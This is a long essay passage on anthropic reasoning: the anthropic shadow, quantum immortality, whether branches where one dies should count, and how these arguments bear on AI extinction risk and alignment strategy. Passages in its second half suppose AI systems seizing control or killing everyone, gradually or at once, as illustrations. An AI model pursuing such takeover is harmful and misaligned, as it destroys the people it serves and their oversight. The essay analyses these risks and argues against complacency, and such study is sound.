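Turchin has a better reply that doesn't require a special reference class. Suppose there were 10,000 planets on which life had a 1 percent chance of lasting until now, and 10 planets on which it was certain to last. About 100 of the dangerous planets and all 10 of the safe ones would still have life. A survivor who knows nothing else about their planet should give odds of 10 to 1 that life there survived by luck.

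The arithmetic is correct, and Thomas has no reason to reject it. The odds that a planet was dangerous started at 1,000 to 1, and survival cut them to 10 to 1. Survival was strong evidence of safety, but not strong enough to outweigh the starting odds. If life then had to survive a second, equally dangerous period, about 1 lucky planet would remain alongside the 10 safe ones, and the odds would become 10 to 1 in favor of safety.

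So the argument depends on how common dangerous planets were at the start. Turchin admits there are no data on this, but cites a 2020 computer simulation by Toby Tyrrell in which chance played a large part in whether planets stayed habitable. He also suggests that the conditions that make a planet dangerous might also make it more likely to produce observers. Comets may have brought Earth its water, and an asteroid cleared the way for mammals by killing the dinosaurs. If intelligent life needs impacts like these, planets without them have no observers.

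Turchin concedes that SIA is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years. He thinks a milder anthropic shadow is still possible, perhaps one that makes us underestimate some risks by a factor of ten.

### A lucky past and a fragile present

Even if life has lasted this long only through enormous luck, a natural catastrophe need not be close. Turchin imagines one that has an even chance of sterilizing Earth in any 100 million years. Life would then have had about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. If the catastrophe had an even chance of striking in any 10 million years, that chance would fall to about 1 in 10^135, but we would still have an even chance of surviving another 10 million years.

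Turchin is more concerned that people could set off a catastrophe that is overdue. He compares the world to an overinflated balloon, which might hold for a while if left alone but will burst if pricked with a pin. The argument applies only if pressure builds up slowly, disaster follows once it reaches a threshold, and human actions push it towards that threshold. We must also be unable to tell where the threshold is, because nobody survives crossing it. Asteroids don't meet these conditions, since nothing people ordinarily do makes an impact more likely.

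Whether past survival is reassuring depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a balloon will burst at some breath between the first and the hundredth, each equally likely. The first breath has a 1 percent chance of bursting it. After 50 safe breaths, the next has a 2 percent chance. But if a coin has the same unknown chance of landing heads on every toss, a run of tails should make you expect heads less. Turchin is right that some dangers grow while nothing happens. However, someone watching the balloon from a safe distance would also calculate 2 percent, so the increase doesn't depend on whether the observer would survive the burst.

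Turchin's main example is global warming. Some climate simulations suggest that a planet like Earth could have a second stable climate with an average temperature of about 57°C, compared with 15°C today. Earth has been about 15°C warmer than now without tipping into it, so the threshold, if we take the record at face value, is between 15°C and 45°C of warming. Turchin divides these figures by ten to allow for the anthropic shadow, which gives 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

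That step is weak because the factor of ten comes from his estimate of how much the shadow shortens Earth's future, and he assumes, with little argument, that it applies equally to degrees of warming. The studies he cites put the threshold for runaway warming at between 3,360 and 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, while the worst standard scenario reaches about 1,000 by 2100. Turchin accepts that these models are the best available and argues only that there is a small chance they are badly wrong.

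He also dismisses the evidence from an episode about 55 million years ago, when temperatures rose by at least 8°C and later returned to normal. The episode might have had a 99 percent chance of ending in disaster, he writes, and we would still see only the history in which it didn't. By Thomas's reasoning, the recovery is evidence that the chance was much lower. Turchin's stronger reply is that conditions were different then and carbon dioxide is now rising much faster.

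A record of survival is useful only to the extent that past dangers resemble present ones. The physicist Adrian Kent made this point about accelerators. Whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits Earth keeps moving at close to the speed of light, whereas the products of a head-on collision between two accelerator beams can be almost at rest, which would give a tiny black hole more time to grow. Earth's long survival of cosmic rays is therefore less reassuring about accelerators than it first appears, even if there is no anthropic shadow. Earth's four-billion-year record contains no earlier case of advanced AI.

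## Whether branches in which one dies should count

Quantum immortality concerns what to expect beforehand, whereas the anthropic shadow concerns what survivors can learn from their past. Miller and Turchin need quantum immortality, or something like it, to be certain that the sleeper who guessed a digit of π will wake. Whether it is true depends mainly on whether branches in which you die should count when you work out what to expect.

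### Nobody experiences being dead

In a 1994 passage that O'Brien discusses, Euan Squires argued that a player of quantum Russian roulette should always expect to survive. If there is no life after death, nobody can observe their own instant death, so the player can observe only survival. Tegmark's quantum gun relies on the same reasoning.

The philosopher David Lewis defended the conclusion in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture he gave in June 2001. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a vial of poison that breaks if a radioactive atom decays. On the many-worlds interpretation, the cat ends up alive in one branch and dead in another. Lewis asked what the cat should expect to experience. He thought "life or death" was a nonsensical answer, because being dead is not an experience. He argued that the cat should ignore the branches in which it dies and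 divide its expectations among the rest.

Lewis had believed this since about 1960, as the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* recounts. He had read a story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter, but copied its customers and killed the originals. Lewis didn't think this was very wicked, provided the killing was painless. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote in a letter, and he said he would gladly reach Melbourne that way instead of spending 17 hours on a plane.

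The story supports quantum immortality less than it first seems to. The copying machine delivers a traveler to Melbourne every time, but each pull of the quantum gun's trigger leaves the person dead in half of the branches by weight. Someone who cares how much of the future contains them could therefore accept the machine and refuse the gun.

Lewis warned that his conclusion implies we should expect to live forever in a worsening state that barely sustains life. *Should we fear quantum torment?* (Aranyosi 2012) calls this a "terrifying corollary". Suppose an accident kills you in 94.9 percent of branches by weight, cripples you in 5 percent and leaves you unhurt in 0.1 percent. If you ignore the branches in which you die, you should be 98 percent sure of being crippled, and you will then face the next accident in that condition.

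Aranyosi's *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) argues for a more reassuring conclusion. It treats Lewis's worry as a problem about which future person counts as you, and draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory that you are whichever future person continues you most closely. But if badly damaged survivors don't count as you, it becomes less certain that some branch always contains someone who does.

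### Why death might count like anything else

In 2000 the philosopher Peter J. Lewis imagined being invited to join Schrödinger's cat in its box for an hour. If you accept, you have a 50 percent chance of dying. If you refuse, you risk a nasty but nonlethal punishment. He argued that the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many-worlds, implies that you should get in, which he considered absurd. David Lewis thought the same implication was a reason to wish such theories were false, but not to believe that they are false.

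Papineau replied in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* that the theory doesn't imply this. Peter Lewis had assumed that you should weigh only the outcomes in which you have a successor, but you could equally well weigh every outcome, including those you won't be there to experience. Suppose refusing to get in the box makes the punishment certain, and that coming out unharmed is worth 0, the punishment −10 and death −1,000. The box is then worth 0 under Lewis's rule, so you get in, but −500 if you weigh every outcome, so you take the punishment.

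Papineau considered three reasons for preferring the first rule. One is that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any is neither good nor bad. He answered that he can reasonably care whether his secret garden flourishes after his death, even if nobody sees it. An outcome without your future experiences can also be worse than one that has them, simply because it lacks something good. And if being dead did not matter, people in a single world should ignore the risk of death too.

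Another reason is that your surviving successor will be certain of having survived, so perhaps you should be certain now that you will survive. Papineau called this premature because your successor will be on a more specific branch than you are, and your chance of survival is still 50 percent when you decide whether to get in the box.

The remaining reason is that branches might not exist without minds to experience them. A branch in which you die would still exist if other people were there to observe it, but Papineau noticed that there would then be "no danger in actions that will probably destroy all sentient life". Of the three reasons, only this one would make human extinction less alarming than a single death. Most versions of many-worlds rule it out because they explain branching by physical processes that don't require an observer.

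Sean Carroll, a physicist who defends many-worlds, makes a simpler case for counting branches in which one dies. Many people dread ceasing to exist, apart from the grief it would cause others, and the branches where that happens are as real as the rest and just as much in their future. Carroll adds that someone who loses a dollar isn't consoled by having won a million in another branch, because the winner and the loser are now different people. Likewise, the survival of some versions of you doesn't compensate the versions who die.

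The philosopher David Wallace agrees that many-worlds mostly shouldn't change how we act. In 80,000 Hours' *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*, he discusses someone who drove home drunk without an accident. The drive may seem worse if there are branches in which the driver killed somebody. Wallace thinks anyone who had thought clearly about small chances of terrible outcomes would already have condemned it.

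### Caring about branches by weight

The alternative to ignoring deaths is to care about all your future branches in proportion to their weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Behavior Principle. Under it, a believer in many-worlds should turn down quantum Russian roulette even for a fortune, because the branches in which the player dies far outweigh those in which the player gets rich.

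Deutsch and Wallace tried to show that any rational person must care about branches in proportion to their weight. They define probabilities through choices. If you are indifferent between getting $20 in the branches where a particle's spin is "up" and getting $10 in every branch, you are giving the "up" branches a probability of 1/2. They then assume, among other things, that your preferences stay consistent over time and that you don't care about the number of branches for its own sake. From these assumptions they derive that your probabilities must equal the branch weights. Critics have disputed nearly every step. If Adlam and Barandes are right that many-worlds cannot account for the Born rule, then many-worlds provides no basis for caring by weight.

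David Lewis objected that believers in many-worlds need a special rule to connect their expectations to the weights of branches. Papineau answered that this rule replaces the usual one connecting expectations to chances, and that nobody has justified the usual rule either. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), Papineau argued that many-worlds explains probability better than the conventional picture.

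Even if you care about branches in proportion to their weight, many-worlds and ordinary chance can still call for different choices. Suppose you are forced to play Russian roulette but can choose between a quantum gun and an ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests choosing the quantum gun if you most want some version of yourself to live on, since one certainly will, and the ordinary gun if you are terrified of dying, since there is then a chance that nobody dies. Similarly, someone who mainly wants humanity to survive somewhere should hope that our fate depends on branch luck, while someone who most wants to avoid extinction in any branch should hope that it is a settled fact.

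### What surviving would confirm

O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2025, calls the two sides "immortalists" and "mortalists". O'Brien accepts that mortalism is tenable but argues that it forces "austere" believers in many-worlds, such as Carroll and Wallace, to add something to their theory. They like the theory because it needs little beyond the quantum state itself.

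The first drawback concerns Papineau's view that the experimenter's ten clicks are no evidence for many-worlds, since the theory guarantees a survivor but not that it will be her. O'Brien compares this view to an argument about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not exist if the constants of physics had been slightly different. One popular explanation is that there are a great many universes with different constants, and observers can find themselves only in one that allows life.

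The philosopher Roger White objected to this explanation in 2000. Suppose each universe has a one in a million chance of allowing life. If there is only one universe, the chance that some universe allows life is one in a million. If there are ten million, it is 99.995 percent. Learning that some universe allows life would therefore multiply the odds in favor of many universes by nearly a million. But White argued that we know something more specific, that *this* universe allows life. The chance of that is one in a million however many others there are, so the odds don't change.

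Both objections replace "some" with "this" or "I", and O'Brien argues that either both succeed or both fail. A mortalist who agrees with Papineau would then have to give up explaining fine-tuning by many universes. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all called such explanations viable. Baxter (2026) extends them in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, arguing that if life is rare enough among possible histories, its existence favors theories in which many histories are real. Baxter deliberately asks why any history has life instead of why ours does, a substitution that White forbids.

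The experimenter was alive before the test and could wonder whether she in particular would survive, whereas nobody was around before the constants took their values to wonder about this universe. O'Brien recognizes this difference but argues that Papineau can use it only by assuming something about personal identity.

### Whether there is a fact about who survived

When a person measures a particle's spin, one successor sees "up" and another sees "down". In Derek Parfit's theory of identity, both continue the original person's psychology, and there is no further fact about which is really the same person. Theodore Sider's theory allows you to say that both will be you. David Lewis's theory holds that there were two people from the start, who shared a past and then diverged.

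On the first two theories, learning that you saw "up" is informative, because someone else with an equal claim to your past saw "down". But if one outcome kills instantly, only one successor is left, and O'Brien argues that for that person "I am the survivor" means only that the survivor is the survivor. On Lewis's theory, there were two people before the shot, one of whom was going to die, and the survivor has learned which one they were. This is what Papineau needs, so Lewis's theory of identity suits the mortalists best, although Lewis himself thought we should expect to live forever. But the theory requires facts about identity that no experiment could detect, and Carroll has rejected any "mystical essence" of a person.

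Papineau's side can reply without relying on hidden facts about identity. An assistant who watches the experimenter survive ten pulls has seen something with a 1 in 1,024 chance whether or not many-worlds is true, and so learns nothing about whether it is true. The two can then talk until they share everything they know. If the experimenter still thinks the odds have moved by a factor of 1,024, they must go on disagreeing, even though they differ only in which of them was in front of the gun. An immortalist can accept this disagreement, but it also counts against their view. Thomas's story of Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars raises the same difficulty for the anthropic shadow.

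In practice, both would suspect the equipment. One person arguing about quantum immortality imagined sitting for an hour in a box that kills the occupant when an atom with a half-life of one minute decays. The chance of surviving is about 1 in 10^18. Even if the chance that somebody forgot to put the atom in the box were only one in a million, that explanation would be about a trillion times more likely than luck.

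### What the Born rule leaves open

O'Brien thinks the mortalists' arguments fail to identify a mistake in the immortalist's reasoning before the experiment. Papineau's 50 percent chance of survival assumes objective chances, but on many-worlds every outcome happens and there are only weights. The dispute is about how those weights should guide expectations. O'Brien also limits the immortalist's rule to the value you get from your own experiences, so you can still care about gardens and grieving relatives.

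O'Brien compares the immortalist to someone asking what sort of home they could offer a child. That person would consider only futures in which they have a child. Where they would live in a childless future is irrelevant to the question, and nobody would accuse them of distorting the probabilities by leaving it out. Similarly, an immortalist who asks what a successor will experience leaves out the branches without successors because they are irrelevant to that question.

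The analogy supports asking what a survivor would experience, but not choosing to stand in front of the gun on that basis alone. Someone deciding whether to have a child has to compare the futures with a child to those without. Someone deciding whether to stand in front of the gun likewise has to compare a future in which they are alive in most branches to one in which they are dead in most.

More fundamentally, O'Brien argues that Deutsch and Wallace's derivation cannot settle the matter, because it shows how to weigh a given set of outcomes but not whether oblivion should be one of them. Wallace admits that he has no decisive argument against expecting to survive. To call immortalists irrational, a mortalist would need either Lewis's theory of identity or a basic principle of rationality requiring everyone to care about every branch. A believer in many-worlds who wants to assume little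 beyond the physics should be reluctant to accept such a principle, since nothing in the physics supports it.

That seems right, but mortalists don't need to call anyone irrational. They can say that they want to go on living in as much of the future as possible. Leaving out the branches where you die is also a choice about what to value, and physics doesn't support it any better. O'Brien allows for this and concludes that, without one of the extra assumptions, there may be no fact about who is right, which leaves the question of which attitude people could live with.

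O'Brien answers with a story set sixty years from now, when physicists discover that the fusion reactors supplying nearly all the world's energy should set off vacuum decay within the next five minutes. But the reactors have run for more than twenty years. Scientists eventually conclude that many-worlds is true and that the reactors are destroying humanity in almost every branch. The mortalists are terrified at first, but nobody can stay terrified for decades in what looks like a peaceful utopia. Shutting the reactors down would cause famine and war, so people keep them running, and a new generation grows up expecting to survive. O'Brien takes this as a sign that immortalism fits human psychology better.

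The story follows only the survivors. Even if the reactors destroyed everyone in only half of the branch weight every five minutes, after twenty years the weight of the branches in the story would be 1 divided by a number with more than 600,000 digits. Everyone in the other branches died, including those who expected to survive, so nobody there can report that this expectation turned out badly.

*Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell*, a forum comment, makes a similar point with a hypothetical pill that gives you violent diarrhea and also convinces you that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who has taken the pill recommends it, but that's no reason to take it. The choice belongs to the person who exists now, who is entitled not to want to die.

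Branches of such tiny weight also may not exist as separate worlds. SelfAwarePatterns' *Is quantum immortality a real thing?* (2025) reports an interview in which Wallace gives interference between branches as a reason to doubt that they do. If branches need a minimum weight to exist, survival would eventually stop being guaranteed.

### Deaths that take time

O'Brien limits the argument to deaths that happen at the moment of branching, such as those caused by vacuum decay. If death comes later, you could be on a fatal branch in the meantime without knowing it, so you can't be certain that you are on a safe one.

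Even vacuum decay is not an entirely clear case. Suppose a bubble that formed 5 billion light-years away is about to reach Earth. If the whole universe branched when the bubble formed, you have been on a doomed branch all your life, but if branching spreads no faster than light, you haven't split yet. O'Brien notes that some supporters of many-worlds think there is no fact about which description is correct.

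Tegmark's quantum gun must kill you before you can notice the result. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, quotes two further conditions: the trigger must be a quantum event, and the shot must be virtually certain to kill you, not just injure you. Tegmark said that most accidents and common causes of death don't meet all three. Bruce doubted that requiring a quantum trigger excludes much, because chaotic processes quickly turn tiny quantum differences into large ones. But Tegmark pointed out that dying people usually lose awareness gradually, so there is often no sharp line between having a successor and not having one.

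A gradual AI catastrophe would fit these conditions badly. Suppose AI systems take control in 90 percent of branches by weight, and it takes a year for everyone to die. During that year, every branch contains people who know what is happening. Even if you ignore the branches in which you are dead, you should be 90 percent sure of finding yourself in a branch where the catastrophe has begun. The immortalist's rule would apply only later, as people died, and would then predict something close to what Lewis feared. It would also give you no reason to expect to avoid a future in which people stayed alive but permanently lost control.

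An AI that killed everyone at once and without warning would come closer to O'Brien's ideal case. But some people would still have to survive in some branches, and they might not if the danger is a settled fact in every branch.

### Taking every bet

Suppose a bet kills you with probability q and otherwise pays you g. If the loss from dying is L, someone who cares about branches by weight should accept only if:

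g × (1 − q) > L × q

Someone who ignores the branches in which they die sets the right-hand side to zero and accepts whenever g is more than zero. If they value their life at $10 million and the chance of death is 1/2, they would take the bet for a cent, whereas someone who counts every branch by its weight would ask for more than $10 million. They would also have the same reason to accept each later bet.

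| Chance of death in each bet | Weight left after 10 bets | After 100 bets | After 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | about 1 in 10^46 |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1 in 10^30 | about 1 in 10^301 |

After 1,000 of the safest bets, the player survives in only one branch in 23,000, where they have collected 1,000 prizes. The rule can also make death look useful. A lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of paying a million dollars is worth a dollar on average. If a machine instantly killed everyone whose ticket lost, the average among surviving branches would rise to a million dollars. Under the rule, using the machine would be the better choice, even though it makes nobody richer.

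Papineau suggested that conflicting so sharply with our evolved caution would count against a theory. Caution presumably evolved because it served our ancestors' interests, but if branches in which one dies don't count, recklessness would have served them better. This argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution favors animals that leave many descendants across most of the branch weight. It would therefore produce caution whatever an individual animal should expect to experience.

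Bets on survival are a poor way to find out what someone expects. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if you are alive tomorrow. If you care about money only while you are alive, you should buy it at any price below a dollar, even if you think you will probably die, because you lose money only in branches where you no longer need it. If you want to leave money to your family, your chance of surviving limits what you should pay. The sleeper in Miller's thought experiment, who has a 10.7 percent chance of waking, should then pay at most 10.7 cents.

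### Making plans that include your death

Christopher King argues that you should treat your own death like any other outcome when you plan ahead. Suppose that instead of ceasing to exist when you die, you become a ghost who can only do nothing, and that this outcome has exactly the value you already gave to dying. The ghost has no effect on the world, so every plan has the same value as before. But you now never cease to exist, so a special rule for reasoning about your own death never applies. The best plan must therefore be the one you would make without such a rule.

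King illustrates this with a coin that either always lands on 0 or lands on 1 half the time. You initially think these equally likely. Before each toss, you state a probability p that it will land on 1, and your friend Timmy receives this many cookies, where x is the result:

1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)

If the coin lands on 1, Timmy still gets his cookies, but you die and the game ends. Suppose you have seen seven zeros. If you think you can't learn from surviving, you will still say 25 percent, but Bayes' rule gives 1 in 258. Before the game begins, you can calculate that planning to say 1 in 258 if you get that far earns Timmy about 30 more cookies on average than planning to say 25 percent.

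One reader objected with a two-round game of Russian roulette. The revolver has one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. You win a large prize for surviving both rounds, a smaller one for stopping after the first, and the smallest for refusing to play. The objector argued that you can't learn anything useful about the number of chambers from surviving the first round, because you could use the information only if you had survived. King replied that you do learn that the revolver has more than one chamber. The objector accepted this but insisted that you learn nothing else.

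King could have gone further. Suppose a revolver with one bullet is equally likely to have 2 or 10 chambers, and you spin the cylinder before each round. Surviving both rounds is worth 100, stopping after surviving one is worth 73, and death is worth 0. Before the game, you have a 70 percent chance of surviving one round and a 53 percent chance of surviving both. Planning to stop after one round is therefore worth 51.1 and planning to play both is worth 53, so you plan to play both. If you survive the first round and think you have learned nothing, you will still put your chance of surviving the second at 70 percent, value playing it at 70, and take the 73 instead, abandoning your plan without a reason. If you use Bayes' rule, your chance of surviving the second round rises to about 76 percent, so playing it is worth more than 73 and you keep to your plan.

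King thinks the same argument defeats quantum immortality, provided you care about branches in proportion to their weight. But an immortalist rejects that condition. The ghost has whatever value you give to death, and an immortalist leaves death out of the calculation.

Immortalists still have trouble sticking to their plans. Suppose a quantum coin lands heads and you get nothing, or lands tails and you choose between $10 and a gamble. The gamble has an even chance of killing you and otherwise pays $12. If you average over the branches in which you end up alive, planning to take the $10 is worth $5 and planning to gamble is worth $4, because the gamble eliminates half of the branches where you would have money. So you plan to take the $10. But once the coin has landed tails, ignoring death makes the gamble worth $12, so you change your mind and gamble.

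You could avoid this by following the path, as in the π example, and giving the survivor of the gamble the whole weight of the tails branch. The plan to gamble is then worth $6, and you will stick to it. But suppose a single measurement gives half the weight to no money, a quarter to $12 and a quarter to death. The outcomes and their weights are the same, yet the gamble is worth $4 again. It is hard to see why its value should depend on whether there is one measurement or two in quick succession. Someone who cares about branches in proportion to their weight has neither problem.

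### The people in the other branches

Suppose the quantum gun's experimenter has a young daughter. Even if the experimenter is right to expect ten clicks, her daughter grows up without her in 1,023/1,024 of the branch weight. What the experimenter will experience doesn't change what happens to her child. If she doesn't buy life insurance because she is sure she will survive, her daughter will also be poor in those branches.

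O'Brien's version of immortalism allows for this, since it applies only to the value you get from your own experiences. An immortalist who wants to live for the sake of loved ones should consider what will happen across all the branches. Peter Lewis likewise had to stipulate that the person in the box didn't care about the suffering of friends and relatives. In O'Brien's fusion story, the problem doesn't arise because everyone dies together.

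An AI that killed everyone would also leave no one to grieve, but caring about people usually means wanting them to live, as well as wanting to spare them grief. An immortalist could try to extend the rule to other people by saying that every victim has a successor in some other branch and has therefore lost nothing. This would imply that painlessly killing a stranger whenever a quantum coin landed tails does the stranger no harm, which hardly anyone who cares about other people could accept.

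Suppose a safety project could raise the weight of the branches in which humanity survives from 10 to 20 percent. An immortalist who cares only about their own experiences might see no reason to help, since they expect to survive either way. But if they care about anyone else, they have a reason to help, because the project would double the weight of the branches in which that person is alive.

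## The view that most survivors got there by ordinary effort

Some people answer the optimistic arguments about AI by granting that humanity will survive in some branches and asking how. If a safety project raises the weight of those branches from 10 to 20 percent, half of the survivors owe their lives to it. That half would be wrong to think that a miracle saved them or that the danger had always been small.

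They answer that the routes to survival that were more likely beforehand are still more likely among survivors, so people who solved alignment through competent work should far outnumber those saved by a freak accident. They add that selection has acted only up to now, so everyone alive today still has the problem ahead of them, including people in branches that will fail.

### Likely routes and miracles

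Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and he also accepts the many-worlds interpretation. One forum user thought these beliefs clashed, because a few branches will turn out well and everything will look fine to the people in them. Another user replied that somebody in those branches still has to solve alignment. Nearly all the weight of the surviving branches should lie in ordinary-looking ones, where slightly different versions of today's researchers did much the same work as here and had better luck with it.

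Let wᵢ be the weight of the branches that survive by route i. Then:

P(route i given survival) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Conditioning on survival divides every route's weight by the same total, so it doesn't change the ratio between any two routes. Many-worlds implies that some very strange branches exist. In one, five cosmic rays might hit a hostile AI's processor at exactly the right places and times to make it crash. But if that route has a weight of 1 in 10^20 and solving alignment through hard work has a weight of 1 in 100, survivors who solved alignment outweigh those saved by cosmic rays by 10^18 to 1.

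Miller and Turchin's sleeper could survive a wrong guess about π only by luck with the coins. People who face a hard alignment problem have other ways to survive, and most survivors will have survived in the most likely of those ways.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment has a 10 percent chance of being easy. If it is easy, humanity survives 90 percent of the time. If it is hard, humanity survives 5 percent of the time through effort and another 0.5 percent through coincidence.

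| What happens | Calculation | Weight | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy and humanity survives | 0.10 × 0.90 | 9% | 64.5% |
| Alignment is hard and effort succeeds | 0.90 × 0.05 | 4.5% | 32.3% |
| Alignment is hard and a coincidence intervenes | 0.90 × 0.005 | 0.45% | 3.2% |
| Total | | 13.95% | 100% |

About 1 survivor in 31 got there by coincidence. Most survivors live in worlds where alignment was easy, so whether most got there by effort depends on what "easy" means. Nearly all survivors owe their survival to someone's work if normal engineering effort was enough, but only a third do if AI would have been safe whatever anyone did.

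The comparison between effort and coincidence also holds for someone who follows the path, as believers in quantum immortality do. Such a person keeps the chance that alignment is hard at 90 percent. If effort succeeds in some branches and fails in others, they should split that 90 percent ten to one between effort (82 percent) and coincidence (8 percent).

Suppose people relax when they hear that most survivors live in easy worlds, and effort then succeeds in only 0.5 percent of hard worlds. Or suppose they take the danger more seriously and raise that figure to 20 percent.

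| Success of effort in hard worlds | Humanity survives | Survivors in easy worlds | Survivors who owe it to effort in hard worlds | Survivors who owe it to coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.9% | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 13.95% | 64.5% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 27.45% | 32.8% | 65.6% | 1.6% |

If humanity relaxes, its chance of survival falls by 29 percent, but history looks more comforting to those who survive. About 91 percent of them will find that alignment was easy, and many may conclude that their ancestors were right not to worry. When people work hardest, most survivors look back on a danger that nearly killed them. The way survivors see the past is therefore a poor guide to what anyone should do beforehand.

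The table may also make relaxing look safer than it is, because it uses the same survival rate for easy worlds whether or not people make much effort. If relaxing cut survival in those worlds from 90 to 70 percent, humanity's overall chance of survival would fall to 7.9 percent, and 89 percent of survivors would still find that alignment was easy.

### Selection up to now

Of 10,000 civilizations in our position, with the same odds as in the first table, about 1,395 will survive. Like the civilizations facing a third hard step, they can't yet tell themselves apart from the rest. If everyone in every civilization relaxed because survivors always look back on a success, about 405 of those 1,395 would die instead.

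A person can believe that selection has strongly shaped our past and still accept this view. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, one character suspects that many timelines have already ended. She adds that if you keep only the histories without an extinction, the AI in them will look increasingly strange and less and less like something that pursues goals. She still concludes that this hardly changes what we should do, which is to try to save the world in the most straightforward way possible.

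She compares people who ignore selection to someone who survives 20 rounds of quantum Russian roulette and decides that the gun must be broken. That person may well be right. If each round has an even chance of killing the player, they would survive a working gun only about one time in a million, so even if they had put the chance of a broken gun at 1 in 1,000 beforehand, they should now be nearly certain of it. But if the gun does work, her warning is sound, because the next shot is as dangerous as the first.

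### Whether you can assume that alignment gets solved

On the forum LessWrong, one writer suggested that humanity's survival so far probably has a single consistent reason, since a long run of separate lucky escapes would be less likely. The writer's default guess was a long period of alignment work during which AI made little progress. But AI actually went from periods of stagnation to enormous training runs, so the writer guessed instead that the luck came early. In this account, the first general AI systems happened not to pursue goals in the world, which inspired people to try to make the first superintelligence the same way. The writer called this a passing intuition and denied that we should assume alignment is easy just because we will die if it isn't.

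A critic asked whether the writer was treating our future survival as evidence, which would make no sense because we aren't sure of it yet. The writer had meant the past, and the critic had two objections to that. First, we can examine the past directly, so a general theory about what survivors should expect to find there adds little, and the critic thought the record shows that we got lucky a few times. Second, our survival supports the writer's theory only if AI that pursued goals would have killed us by now, and the critic thought this had happened in almost no worlds. The writer considered it possible, because a superintelligence might need much less computing power than the largest language models use.

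They also disagreed about what a future success would show. The critic said that if we learned that humanity had solved alignment, we should think it more likely that alignment was easy by default, but that we shouldn't draw that conclusion yet because it hasn't happened. The writer agreed that we shouldn't draw it yet, but denied that success would show alignment was easy. On the many-worlds interpretation, the writer argued, some branches are certain to solve it. If you find yourself in one, you learn that you are in such a branch, but the relative probabilities of the different ways of succeeding stay the same.

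In the worked example, the writer is right about the relative probabilities. Easy worlds, effort and coincidence have weights in the ratio 20 to 10 to 1 before anyone knows the outcome, and the same ratio among survivors. The critic is also right that the chance of alignment being easy rises from 10 to 64.5 percent, because failure removes most of the hard worlds and few of the easy ones. The chance stays at 10 percent only if the writer treats success as equally certain in easy and hard worlds, which is the assumption behind following the path.

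The writer defended that assumption with a thought experiment about a machine that uses quantum randomness to kill you with a probability very close to 1. If you built the machine correctly, you learn nothing about it from surviving. But this condition assumes that the machine works, and whether it works is the only thing you could have learned. People who don't know how hard alignment is are like someone who isn't sure they built the machine correctly.

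So both of them imply that someone alive today should put the chance that alignment is easy at 10 percent in this example. The 64.5 percent figure applies to people who already know that humanity survived.

### Planning inside a comfortable assumption

People can reach the same complacency without any argument about observers. They reason that if alignment is hard, we are dead whatever we do, so we may as well assume that it's easy and plan for that. Yudkowsky attacked this reasoning in an essay that urged people to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant improving its chances of survival even if they stay very low.

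Yudkowsky's main objection is that surviving worlds probably contain people who kept working on the problem as it really was until something unexpectedly went their way, and who had the resources and judgment to use it. People who have bet on one particular piece of good fortune are badly placed to use a different one. Yudkowsky also thinks surprises usually make hard things harder. If an engineer is fundamentally wrong about rockets, the rocket will explode sooner than expected rather than reach its target on half the fuel.

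He adds that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it's true and so may as well suppose it false. If they make five such assumptions, each independent of the others and with a 1 in 5 chance of being right, their plan applies to 1 possible world in 3,125. Yudkowsky says the argument could justify at most one such gamble, and that in his experience the people who make them don't keep count.

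The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, including how likely doom is, but accepts this point. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that even if alignment turns out to be easy, you would probably have predicted the wrong way for it to be easy.

Suppose there are ten ways alignment could be easy, each with a 1 percent chance, and a 90 percent chance that it's hard. One group prepares for a single easy way and, if that way turns out to be the real one, raises the chance of survival from 90 to 100 percent. This adds 0.1 percentage points to humanity's overall chance. Another group raises survival in hard worlds by only 2 points, which adds 1.8 points overall. The first group adds less partly because it has to guess the right way and partly because people in easy worlds would mostly have survived without its work.

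It still makes sense to concentrate on worlds where effort could change the result, rather than on the worst case, because effort achieves nothing if alignment is impossible. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends something close to this. In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win, and a good player who is far behind plays as if that card will come. The essay accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is probably doomed and should maximize its log odds of survival, but objects that "dying with dignity" is a depressing slogan that won't help people do so.

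One commenter worried that looking for outs would bring back the habit Yudkowsky had warned about. They argued that if your out is that the next few turns will go better than you expect, you would usually do better to strengthen your position generally, and that you can't play to your outs until you know the game well enough to identify them. Another commenter agreed that finding outs is hard, but replied that anyone trying to gain "dignity" faces the same difficulty.

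A third person in these discussions distinguished two kinds of research that look like long shots. The first probably won't work, but if it does, it will help in the world we most likely live in. The second is more likely to achieve its own goals but helps only if the world is unusually favorable. This person wanted more of the first kind and thought nearly everyone was doing the second.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both recommend measuring progress in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. Doubling the odds always counts as the same amount of progress, although it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival when starting from 1 in 1,000 and almost 17 when starting from 50 percent. With this measure, someone very pessimistic can see that their work still achieves something, and how much more the same work would achieve if they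 are too pessimistic.

### Whether surviving worlds look like ours

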